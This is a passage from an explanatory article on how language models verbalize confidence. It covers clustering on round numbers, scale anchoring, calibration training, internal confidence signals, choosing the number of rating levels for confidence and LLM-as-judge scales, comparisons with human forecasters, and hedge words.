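| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
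| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

The accuracy figures are averages over the three datasets. Multiples of five are 21 of the 101 possible values but made up 88.7% to 96.5% of each model's reports.

Dai and Wang summarise the clustering with entropy, which measures how varied a set of reports is. If a share p of the reports has a given value, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

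summed over all the values. A model that always gave the same number would have an entropy of 0, and one that used two numbers equally often would have an entropy of 1. Equal use of all 101 values would give 6.66 bits. The published entropies run from 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.88 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, about as much variety as two to four equally common values would give. Entropy measures variety and not quality, though. A model that picked its confidence at random would come close to 6.66 bits, and its scores would be worthless.

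The most common values were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, hardly more than its overall accuracy of 78%. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95. LLaMA-4-Maverick was right on 79% of the answers it rated 90, the same as Gemini at 100, so the gap between those two ratings reflected how the models use the scale rather than how reliable they are.

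Some of these published figures contradict each other. If 68.4% of Gemini's reports were 100 and 92.1% fell on three values, the entropy must be at least 1.37 bits, well above the published 0.95. The accuracy figures also conflict with the published AUROC, because they imply that roughly six in ten of Gemini's wrong answers were rated 100, and no correct answer can be rated higher than those. That limits AUROC to about 0.65 on any of the three datasets, but the published average is 0.79.

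The confidence scores clearly cluster. Even the most varied set of scores that fits the published shares would have an entropy of only about 3 bits. Other researchers have found the same pattern in other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that more than 90% of ratings are near the maximum in instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of scores from three small reasoning models were below 0.5, and that wrong answers received much the same high scores as right ones.

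### Moving the ends of the scale

A model might report 95 because it estimates that its answer is very likely right, or because it tends to write that number. Dai and Wang changed the scale to distinguish between these explanations. If the model is reporting an estimate, it should convert that estimate to the new scale. On a scale from 60 for "no confidence" to 100 for "absolute certainty", a confidence of 95% becomes 98.

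Researchers started the confidence scale at 20, 40 and 60 instead of 0, and measured what psychologists call metacognitive efficiency. This compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence captures all the information behind the answers, and 0 means it captures none.

Raising the lower end of the scale to 20 made no significant difference. Raising it to 40 reduced efficiency by 0.07 to 0.11, and raising it to 60 reduced efficiency by 0.16 to 0.23. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 on the standard scale to 0.69 on the scale from 60 to 100. The reports also bunched together. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the standard scale. They would have covered about 5 points on the scale from 60 to 100 if the model had converted its scores proportionally, but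 they covered only about 3.

So the models didn't translate their confidence properly, but they didn't just repeat their usual numbers either, or GPT-5.2's reports would still have covered 12 points. Some of the fall in efficiency may come from how Dai and Wang measured it. They converted every scale to 0–1 and counted scores above a fixed cut-off, 0.9 or 0.95, as high confidence. On the standard scale, a report of 95 converts to 0.95 and passes the lower cut-off. On the scale from 60 to 100, it converts to (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 and fails. A model that wrote the same numbers on both scales could therefore get a different efficiency.

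### Scales with odd ends

Dai and Wang found clearer evidence with scales that don't end on round numbers (0–73, 14–86 and 7–79). About a fifth of the values on these scales are multiples of five, as on the standard scale, yet multiples of five still made up 68.5% to 82.6% of the reported scores. Efficiency fell by 0.06 to 0.10.

On the standard scale, Gemini rated 68.4% of its answers 100. If it had given those same answers 73 on the 0–73 scale, at most 32% of its reports could have been multiples of five. The actual share was 82.4%. So for at least half of all the questions, Gemini replaced its top rating with a round number that was not the maximum of the new scale.

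The 0–97 scale is only three points shorter than the standard one. Multiples of five made up 93.8% of Gemini's reports on it, so at most 6.2% were 97. Efficiency fell in all six models, but only by 0.02. Dai and Wang conclude that 100 is a particularly strong anchor. Their check for invalid answers doesn't show how often models still wrote 100, because it counts a number as out of range only if it falls outside the scale by more than 5% of the scale's width. On the 0–97 scale that margin is 4.85 points, so 100 counts as valid.

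The 3–38 scale caused the largest disruption. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of reports were out of range, and efficiency fell to between 0.40 and 0.72. Multiples of five made up 58.3% to 68.4% of reports, compared with 19% if the models had used every value equally. These results probably reflect more than a preference for round numbers. People normally read a confidence of 38 as doubt, but on this scale it meant certainty, so a model that got this wrong would do badly even without that preference.

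### Temperature and token probabilities

Clustering could also come from the way the software picks tokens. If a model gave 95 a probability of 0.40, 92 a probability of 0.35 and 88 a probability of 0.25, software that always picks the most probable token would write 95 every time, even though the other two numbers have a combined probability of 0.60.

Dai and Wang tested whether the preference for round numbers comes from how the software picks tokens. They raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, from 0, where the software picks the most probable token, to 1, where it draws from the model's own probabilities. On MMLU, the share of scores that were multiples of five fell only from 94.2% to 88.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 88.7% to 81.4% for LLaMA-4-Maverick, so the preference is mostly in the probabilities themselves.

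Token probabilities read directly from two open models were also concentrated on multiples of five. On the 0–100 scale, these multiples had 92.4% of the probability among the five most probable tokens for the confidence score in LLaMA-4-Maverick, and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a 0–20 scale, the shares fell to 67.3% and 69.8%.

Dai and Wang attribute models' strong preference for certain numbers to how often different numbers appear in training text. That is plausible, but none of these tests measures that frequency, and the token probabilities only show the same preference before the model outputs a number. Models could also have learned to round from people, who usually round their own estimates of confidence. Later training that rewards confident answers could also favour the top of the scale. The experiments don't show what causes the preference.

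### Training can spread the scores out

Wang and colleagues studied why the clustering persists when developers try to remove it through training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it generates and becomes more likely to produce what earned a high reward. One method rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its scores stayed concentrated on a few values.

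The mathematics explains why. Suppose a model can give one of several confidence values, and value i has probability πᵢ and expected reward uᵢ. If J is the average reward over all the values, the training signal that raises or lowers value i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

A value that the model rarely gives therefore gets a very weak signal, however good it is. For example, a model might choose between 0.95 and 0.60 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct. Excluding the reward for correctness, the expected reward is −0.3625 for 0.95 and −0.24 for 0.60, so 0.60 is better. The signal favouring 0.60 is about 0.031 if the model gives that value half the time, but only about 0.00012, or 250 times weaker, if it gives it once in a thousand times.

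Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the model on examples that covered the whole scale. They sampled 50 responses to each question and scored each response 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The target confidence for a response was the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were correct. If 30 were correct, the target was 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then chose equal numbers of examples for each target value.

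After this preparation, the same reinforcement learning gave more varied scores and better results than it did alone. Average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general ones, while AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 and from 0.694 to 0.713. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 21 allowed values instead of 101, the model's stated confidence was less accurate on the maths benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.121, but it ranked its answers about as well, with almost the same AUROC.

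Training can therefore change this clustering, so it isn't an unavoidable result of writing numbers as tokens. But a developer who uses a commercial model through an API usually can't retrain it this way and has to work with the scores it gives.

### Looking for a finer signal inside the model

A model that gives two answers the same rating of 95 may still have an internal signal that separates them. The study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gives the most detailed account so far of where stated confidence comes from. Most of their experiments used trivia questions and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, and a request to choose one of ten labelled confidence ranges.

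The study found that the model works out its confidence before it reaches the request for a rating. The key position is the line break just after the answer, where the activations, the internal values the network computes at each token, already influence the rating. A model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on the request that comes later.

Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations from 25 answers rated "almost certain" and, separately, from 25 rated "no chance". The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to confidence. Shifting the activations at the line break in this direction raised the ratings, and shifting them the other way lowered them. The same change at the next token had no effect.

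In another experiment, researchers took the activations at the line break from an answer with a low rating and inserted them while the model processed an answer with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two highly rated answers had much less effect, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just about the text of the answer.

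Kumaran and colleagues blocked connections between positions to trace how the information reaches the output, this time using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking access to the line break from the position that produces the rating changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking that position's access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10%, no more than a control did. The model appears to retrieve a stored assessment instead of making a new one when it reaches the request.

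The stored assessment also contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

The steering, patching and swap results also held for a 0–100 prompt, so a similar process seems to produce numbers and phrases. But these results don't show that the internal signal is finer than the reported number. Stronger shifts in the activations moved the average rating further, but an average can change gradually even if each rating jumps from one level to the next. If a shift moves one answer in ten from 0.85 to 0.95, the average rises by 0.01. The statistical models that read confidence from the activations learned to predict the midpoints of the ten ranges, so they can't reveal distinctions within a range. A direct test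 would take many answers that a model rated 95 and check whether its activations predict which are correct.

There is some indirect evidence that a model can have information about the correctness of its answers that it doesn't express in its numbers. In Kumaran's study of withheld answers, almost all of Gemma 4's usable numbers on MMLU-Pro were 100, and they ranked its answers no better than chance, while its labelled ranges did clearly better. The comparison is imperfect because the usable numbers covered only some of the questions.

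A model's internal information about its accuracy may be separate from the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used simple linear models to read both how often Qwen-2.5-7B-Base answers correctly and the confidence it states from the model's activations. The two lay in almost perpendicular directions, so a change in one does little to predict a change in the other. A scale with more values would let a model report its stated confidence more finely, but wouldn't necessarily add the separate information about accuracy.

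### Levels without definitions

Confidence ratings also cluster when models use keyword levels. Magistral Small, a reasoning model that Kumaran and colleagues also tested, had ten labelled ranges to choose from but chose "almost certain" for about 92% of its answers to trivia questions. Clustered numbers can still be useful for ranking answers. On about 8,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.73 with a 0–100 scale and 0.71 with labelled ranges. Its ECE was 0.16 with numbers and 0.12 with ranges, so the numbers ranked answers slightly better but were less well calibrated. Yoon and colleagues found the same trade-off on average.

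The clustering affects how people should read the scores. If a model reports only 90, 95 and 100, minimum scores of 91 and 95 accept the same answers. ECE also becomes more sensitive to how answers are binned. For LLaMA-4-Maverick on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.115 with ten bins of equal width and 0.078 when the same reports were divided into ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

A model that gives only a few round numbers is in effect already using a short list of levels, but without a stated meaning for each. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, its accuracy was 89% on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA, so the meaning of a 95 depended on the questions. Labelled ranges at least define each level, so a developer can check the model against the definition. With a bare 95, the developer has to use graded answers to find out what accuracy it corresponds to.

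## How many levels a scale should have

If a model uses only a few round numbers on a 0–100 scale, a developer might as well use fewer values. The developer can either keep the 0–100 prompt and round the scores afterwards, or put a shorter scale in the prompt. Developers can work out how much rounding degrades the scores with simple arithmetic, but they need an experiment to find out how a model responds to a shorter scale.

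### What rounding costs

Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated, so answers rated 0.82 are right 82% of the time. A developer groups the scores into levels and replaces each score p with the average score m of its level. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected Brier score becomes

E[(m − y)²] = E[(p − y)²] + E[(p − m)²]

The first term on the right is the Brier score before rounding. The second term is the variance of the scores within their levels, which is the amount that rounding adds. Expanding the left side also produces a term with (m − p) × (p − y), but this term averages to zero because the outcomes at each score p average p.

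For example, suppose a level contains equal numbers of answers rated 0.82 and 0.98. Their average Brier score is 0.0836. If the developer rates them all 0.90, the average rises to 0.09. The difference is 0.0064, or 0.08², because each rating moved by 0.08.

When scores spread evenly across a level of width w, their variance is w²/12. Five equal levels therefore add 0.0033 to the Brier score, and ten add 0.0008. A 0–20 scale, with steps of 0.05, adds about 0.0002. Evenly spread, calibrated scores give a Brier score of 0.1667, compared with 0.25 for rating every answer 0.5. Five levels lose 4% of that improvement, and ten lose 1%.

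The loss matters more if most scores fall between 0.8 and 1, as they often do with language models. The table assumes perfect calibration and equally wide levels across the whole 0–1 range.

| Scores | Brier, scores spread over 0–1 | AUROC | Brier, scores spread over 0.8–1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 0.1667 | 0.833 | 0.0867 | 0.685 |
| Ten levels | 0.1675 | 0.830 | 0.0875 | 0.639 |
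| Five levels | 0.1700 | 0.820 | 0.0900 | 0.500 |

The Brier score rises by the same amount in both cases. But when all the scores are above 0.8, a five-level scale puts every answer in the top level, so the scores can no longer rank the answers. A ten-level scale spreads the answers over two levels and keeps three-quarters of the improvement over a constant score.

The position of the levels can therefore matter more than their number. Five levels that divide the range from 0.8 to 1 would add only 0.0001 to the Brier score of these answers.

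### How a coarse scale could still help

Rounding can't add information, because anyone with the original scores can work out the rounded ones. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on improving forecasts, makes a related point about the Brier score, which it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within each bin, and it is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the bins could achieve. Merging two bins can raise that minimum but can't lower it.

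The split is exact only if every bin contains a single forecast value. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that when a bin contains several values, the split holds approximately if they are close together. Keyword levels avoid this approximation because each level has one value.

Rounded confidence scores can have a better Brier score than the originals. If a model gives every answer a confidence score of 1.00 and gets 80% right, its Brier score is 0.20. Rounding to the midpoint of the top level on a five-level scale changes each confidence score to 0.90, and the Brier score falls to 0.17. But this gain comes from lowering overconfident scores. Subtracting 0.1 from every score would give the same gain without merging any of them.

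Rounding can also raise AUROC if the small differences it removes mostly put wrong answers above correct ones. The original scores still contain more information, because a developer with enough graded answers to notice the problem could reverse those differences.

A coarse scale can therefore help in only two ways. It can change what the model reports, or it can make the reports easier to correct. Correction is easier with fewer levels because each level has more graded answers. Suppose a developer uses N graded answers to estimate the accuracy of each of K levels separately. For calibrated scores spread evenly over 0–1, rounding and estimation error together add approximately

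1/(12K²) + K/(6N)

to the Brier score of future answers. This is smallest when K is the cube root of N. With 1,000 graded answers the best number of levels is ten, at a cost of 0.0025. Five levels would cost 0.0042 and 101 would cost about 0.017. A developer who fits a smooth curve to the scores estimates fewer quantities and can use a finer scale.

### Confidence scales from 0–5 to 0–100

Dai and Wang tested shorter scales by changing the numbers in the confidence prompt. They ran the six models from their main study and a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five scales. Efficiency again means metacognitive efficiency, and higher is better. The efficiency figures are averages over all seven models, and the ECE figures are averages over the main six.

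| Scale | Values on the scale | Efficiency | ECE | Counts as high confidence at a 0.9 cut-off | At a 0.95 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.142 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.123 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.100 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.77 | 0.123 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.76 | 0.128 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest efficiency for every model, and the 0–5 scale had the lowest. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 persisted at three temperatures and, for GPT-5.2, with two alternative prompts. Task accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales, so changes in the answers don't explain the result.

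The last two columns show a problem with the metric. After applying the cut-off to the converted scores, Dai and Wang calculated

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right answers with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and z converts a share to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by a similar measure of task performance.

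On the 0–5 scale, a 4 converts to 0.8 and counts as low confidence. Only a 5, which the prompt defines as absolute certainty, counts as high. A model could rate its mostly right answers 4 and its mostly wrong ones 2, and its result on the metric would not reflect the difference. The poor result for 0–5 is therefore partly due to where the cut-off falls. Dai and Wang acknowledge that a single cut-off is a limitation and suggest an analysis over the full range. AUROC would provide one, but they report it only for the standard scale.

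The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer, because the 0.9 cut-off divides both scales at about the same point. However, some of the efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with the confidence ratings behind them. On MMLU, about 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers had the maximum rating. To reach the published meta-d′ of 1.48 at the 0.9 cut-off, Gemini would also have had to rate about a quarter of all its answers between 91 and 99 and get all of them right. That is very unlikely for a model that got 17% of its maximum-rated answers wrong.

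The calibration advantage of the 0–20 scale also depends on how answers are binned. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on 0–20. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the figures were 0.051 and 0.048. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the advantage of 0–20 also shrank, from 0.033 to 0.003.

There is better evidence that the shorter scale changed the scores models gave. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's confidence scores was 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale and 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to about three and seven equally common values, respectively. LLaMA-4-Maverick's entropy rose from 1.95 to 3.02 bits. Rounding the 0–100 scores to the shorter scale could not have caused these increases, because merging values never increases entropy. However, greater variety doesn't guarantee that the scores are more informative.

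The 0–5 result is also weak evidence about five keyword levels. On the 0–5 scale, where 5 means absolute certainty, a model that is 90% sure has to choose between 4 and 5, which convert to 0.8 and 1. With five labelled ranges, it could choose the top range, 0.8–1.0, whose midpoint is 0.9.

### Scales for rating strength and quality

Strength ratings have no answer key, so researchers often compare them with human ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on three scales. The items covered similarity of meaning, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

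Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other. Agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

This result doesn't show that five or six levels are best. The experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many values were available, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone using 0–5 could give a 3.7, for example. If fewer levels explained the result, 0–10 should also have done better than 0–100, but it did worse.

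The students changed scales too, so a difference in agreement could come from the people as well as the models. The 0–10 scale produced the lowest agreement among the students and the highest among the models. The best scale also varied by benchmark, with 0–5 best on four of the six, 0–100 for similarity of meaning and 0–10 for chatbot answers. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale rose from 0.704 to 0.784, a larger change than the gap between the best and worst scales in the main result.

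*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) avoided one of these problems by keeping the human scale fixed. People rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 1,000 sentences from 1 to 7. Ten recent reasoning models rated the same sentences on four scales, and the researchers converted every score to the 1–7 range. The finer scales (0–1 with two decimals and 0–100) had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3).

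Some of that difference is unavoidable. The human score for each sentence was an average over at least ten people, so it was rarely a whole number. If those scores were evenly spread, even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would be off by 0.25 points on average.

The numerals also affected the ratings. The scales 1–7 and −3 to 3 both have seven levels, but models using −3 to 3 overestimated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated 0 as neutral instead of as the middle of the toxicity scale. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the problem. Switching among the other scales changed the average toxicity bias by only 0.07 points.

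Finer scales have a clearer advantage when a program has to pick the best of several candidates. In Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, three models rated 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. They used a yes-or-no verdict, a 1–5 scale with a name for each level, and a 0–100 scale with names only for the ends. To measure how much of each scale the models used, the researchers calculated the effective number of levels,

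D = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of answers with a given score. The sum is the chance that two random answers have the same score. If a model used five scores equally often, D would be 5.

The 1–5 scale had 3.3 to 4.2 effective levels by this formula, and the 0–100 scale had 7.0 to 9.9. So a scale with 20 times as many values gave about two to three times as many effective levels. The extra levels still reduced ties. Two or more answers shared the top score for 77% to 78% of prompts with the yes-or-no verdict, 60% to 66% with 1–5, and 40% to 47% with 0–100.

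Gondara and colleagues then checked how often a judge's top-rated answer was also one that GPT-4 had rated highest, with ties broken at random. For one judge, a DeepSeek model, the rate was 51% with a yes-or-no scale, 58% with 1–5 and 61% with 0–100. The 0–100 scale also did best for the other two judges. These rates measure agreement with GPT-4, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean better judgement.

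The choice of metric can hide this advantage. Kendall's τ_b, a common measure of how well two rankings agree, adjusts for tied scores. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Then τ_b is about 0.82, although a program picking at random between the accepted answers would choose A only half the time. Another version, τ_a, does not adjust for ties and gives 0.67. The yes-or-no verdict was the best format for two of the three judges when measured by τ_b, but the worst of these three formats for all the judges when measured by τ_a.

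Better rankings didn't measurably improve models trained on the selected answers. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 small models and found no reliable difference between the formats, although their experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points.

A study of persuasion also supports using a somewhat finer scale. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of replies from an online debate forum, where only one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. A model scored each reply for six persuasion strategies, such as distraction and attacks on reputation, and the reply with the higher average score was the predicted winner.

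| Scale for each strategy | Accuracy with Gemma-3-12B | Accuracy with OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.6% | 58.9% |
| 1–7 | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| 1–10 | 62.8% | 60.1% |

On the 807 test pairs, moving from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale gave Gemma 18 more correct predictions and o3 10 more. This is weak evidence, though both models improved at each step. Averaging also makes the test easier on coarse scales, because the average of six scores from 1 to 5 can take 25 different values. A program that used a single score would have far more ties.

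Agreement between judges is an imperfect reason to prefer a scale with fewer levels, because judges with fewer options agree more often by chance and can all agree on the wrong score. In *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory in language models, three judges gave the same score to 40% of 30 samples on a five-point rubric and to 13% on a ten-point one. The five-point rubric also had the lowest variance after adjustment for the length of the scale, which is better evidence of consistency, but 30 samples is too few to settle the question.

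### The case against rounding

The strongest evidence for fine scales comes from human forecasters. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. Participants gave numerical probabilities, and the researchers rounded these to the midpoints of coarser levels to measure how much the Brier scores worsened.

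The table shows the average percentage increase in the Brier score per question. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven levels, narrow at the ends | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three equal levels | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two equal levels | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

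Rounding made forecasts less accurate in every group, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The formula for evenly spread scores predicts that seven equal levels add 0.0017 to the Brier score, or 1.1% of the overall average of 0.153. The median increase for all forecasters was 1.2%. With two levels, the formula predicts a 14% increase, but the median increase was 22%. Many forecasts were close to 0 or 1, far from the two levels' midpoints of 0.25 and 0.75.

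The first two rows of the table show how much the position of the levels matters. Both scales have seven levels, but the first follows the terms that US intelligence guidelines recommended and reserves its outer levels for probabilities of at most 5% and at least 95%. The superforecasters' average loss was 6.1% with this scale and 40.4% with the other.

The very large percentages partly reflect how low the superforecasters' Brier scores were. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal levels, makes the error about 50 times larger, but still only 0.005.

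Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels each person could use before further detail stopped making a statistically detectable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. People who had received an hour of randomly assigned training in probability could use about 0.65 more levels than similar people who had not. Education and numeracy made no clear difference, and neither did a habit of giving forecasts that weren't multiples of ten, so giving more precise numbers was not in itself a sign that a person could use more levels.

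These estimates probably understate the value of precision, because a small loss is hard to detect. Gregory Lewis makes this argument in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He expects removing digits from any informative forecast to make it slightly worse, even if a study is too small to measure the effect. The last digit is useful if events rated 43% happen even slightly more often than events rated 42%, even if the forecaster can't reliably tell the two apart.

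An intermediate number can also express doubt about which round number is right. Someone who thinks the probability is either 10% or 15%, and more likely 10%, might reasonably say 12%. Rounding that to 10% hides the doubt and introduces an error of one-sixth into any calculation that multiplies by the probability.

Lewis accepts that rounding would help if people had only a few distinct levels of belief and the variation between them was noise. He finds this implausible, partly because superforecasters often use intermediate values. If those values were noise, the best forecasters would be making a mistake that worse forecasters avoid.

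Another way to avoid false precision is to keep the precise estimate and say how much it might change. A forecaster could give a famine a 12% chance and add that five more hours of research would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. A level such as "unlikely" combines the probability and the doubt about it in one vague word.

Lewis also writes that rounding percentages to tenths loses half the information. This is true of the scale's capacity, which falls from 6.7 bits with 101 values to 3.5 bits with 11, but the loss in accuracy is much smaller. For evenly spread, calibrated forecasts, ten levels keep 99% of the improvement in Brier score over a constant forecast of 50%.

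### Whether the argument carries over to models

The human result applies to language models only if small differences between the models' scores reflect differences in accuracy. In the tournament, rounding people's forecasts did harm, which it would not have done if the last digits were noise. Models that mostly choose among 90, 95 and 100 come closer to the case in which Lewis allows that rounding could help. People also prefer round numbers, but less strongly. About 74% of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% of the reports from the models that Dai and Wang tested on the standard scale.

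Training might make the finer values useful. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use the whole scale, it was better calibrated on maths problems with 101 values than with 21. A limit found in one model therefore may not apply to others, especially those trained on confidence.

The original number would also have to be a good predictor of what the model would report on a coarser scale. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasters' existing numbers rather than asking them to answer in words or levels. They argued that people must decide where a judgement falls on the number line before they can choose a term for it. That may be reasonable for trained forecasters, but it's doubtful for language models. GPT-5.2 gave more varied reports on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, and Kumaran found only weak agreement between the numbers and the labelled ranges that models gave for the same answers.

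Finally, the developer would have to justify the extreme scores. Superforecasters lost accuracy when rounding moved their forecasts away from 0 and 1, because those forecasts were usually right. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven equal levels improved the median Brier score by 0.5% but made the average worse. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both the median and the average. Rounding could help an overconfident model in the same way, but the developer could get that benefit by correcting the scores without rounding them.

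A developer who already has a model's numbers should still store them unrounded, because rounding can remove any ranking they provide. If a model reports only 90, 95 and 100, for example, ten equal levels would put all three in the top one. For a new scale, it makes sense to test about 10 to 20 levels first, with narrower levels where scores are likely to cluster.

An experiment could separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of rounding. Researchers would fix a set of answers, ask a model to rate its confidence in each on both a 0–100 scale and a list of ten ranges, and round the numbers to the same ten ranges. If the ranges the model chose predicted correctness better than the rounded numbers, the shorter scale would have improved the reports. If the unrounded numbers did better than both, the extra digits would be worth keeping.

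## Whether confidence words mean the same thing each time

The main objection to keyword levels is that a word's meaning can vary from one use to the next. Unlike a confidence of 0.7, which has a fixed definition, "likely" has no numerical value until someone assigns it one. If a model's "likely" answers are right 60% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another, a program that always converts the word to 0.7 will overestimate the model's accuracy on the first set and underestimate it on the second.

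The force of this objection depends on who chooses the words and who turns them into numbers.

| What the prompt asks for | Who supplies the number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge in the model's own words | The researcher, afterwards, from readers' judgements or graded answers | Readers disagree, the model may not use words as readers do, and rare phrases have few graded answers |
| A word from a fixed list | The researcher, afterwards, for each word on the list | The model may still not use words as readers do, but the researcher can check every word |
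| A word from a fixed list with stated ranges | The prompt, in advance | The model may ignore the ranges, and people who see only the word don't know its range |

Most of the evidence that words are unstable comes from freely chosen hedges.

### The accuracy behind a hedge

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be useful if it always used the word the same way. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They ignored what hedges mean to people and defined a hedge's value as the share of answers containing it that were correct. If a model wrote "fairly certain" in 200 answers and got 150 of them right, the value would be 0.75.

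The researchers gave seven models questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, maths, medicine and law. They prompted the models to include one hedge per answer, in any wording. Answers without a hedge formed their own category. The researchers worked out the value of each hedge on one dataset's training questions, then used those values as confidence scores on test questions from the same dataset or a different one. They also asked the models for a number from 0 to 100.

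| Source of the confidence score | Average ECE over seven models |
|---|---|
| Hedges, with values from the same dataset | 0.082 |
| Hedges, with values from another dataset | 0.177 |
| A number from 0 to 100 | 0.166 |

Hedges have a much lower ECE than numbers within a dataset, but the comparison is unfair because the hedges got their values from graded answers to similar questions, while the numbers were used uncorrected. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy on the training questions would also produce a low ECE, without using the hedges.

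Liu and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of answers containing each hedge varied, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Accuracy for a given hedge varied by 23% between datasets, while accuracy for different hedges varied by 20% within a dataset. Some of the 20% was noise, because the analysis included hedges with as few as ten answers. With a minimum of 100 answers per hedge, the variation between hedges fell to 12%, but the variation between datasets was still 24%. Accuracy therefore depended more on the dataset than on the hedge.

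The order of the hedges also changed from dataset to dataset. The rank correlation between their values on different datasets averaged only 0.21, and the most consistent model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37.

Much of the change in values followed the difficulty of the questions. The correlation between a hedge's value and the model's overall accuracy on a dataset averaged 0.76. The models evidently didn't switch to weaker hedges often enough when the questions got harder. Numbers drift in the same way, as GPT-5.2's ratings of 95 showed, so drift alone isn't a reason to prefer them to words.

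More accurate models used hedges more consistently across datasets, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and variation. This is encouraging for newer models, but the correlation is based on seven models, the best of which was GPT-4o.

### The model's own confidence behind a hedge

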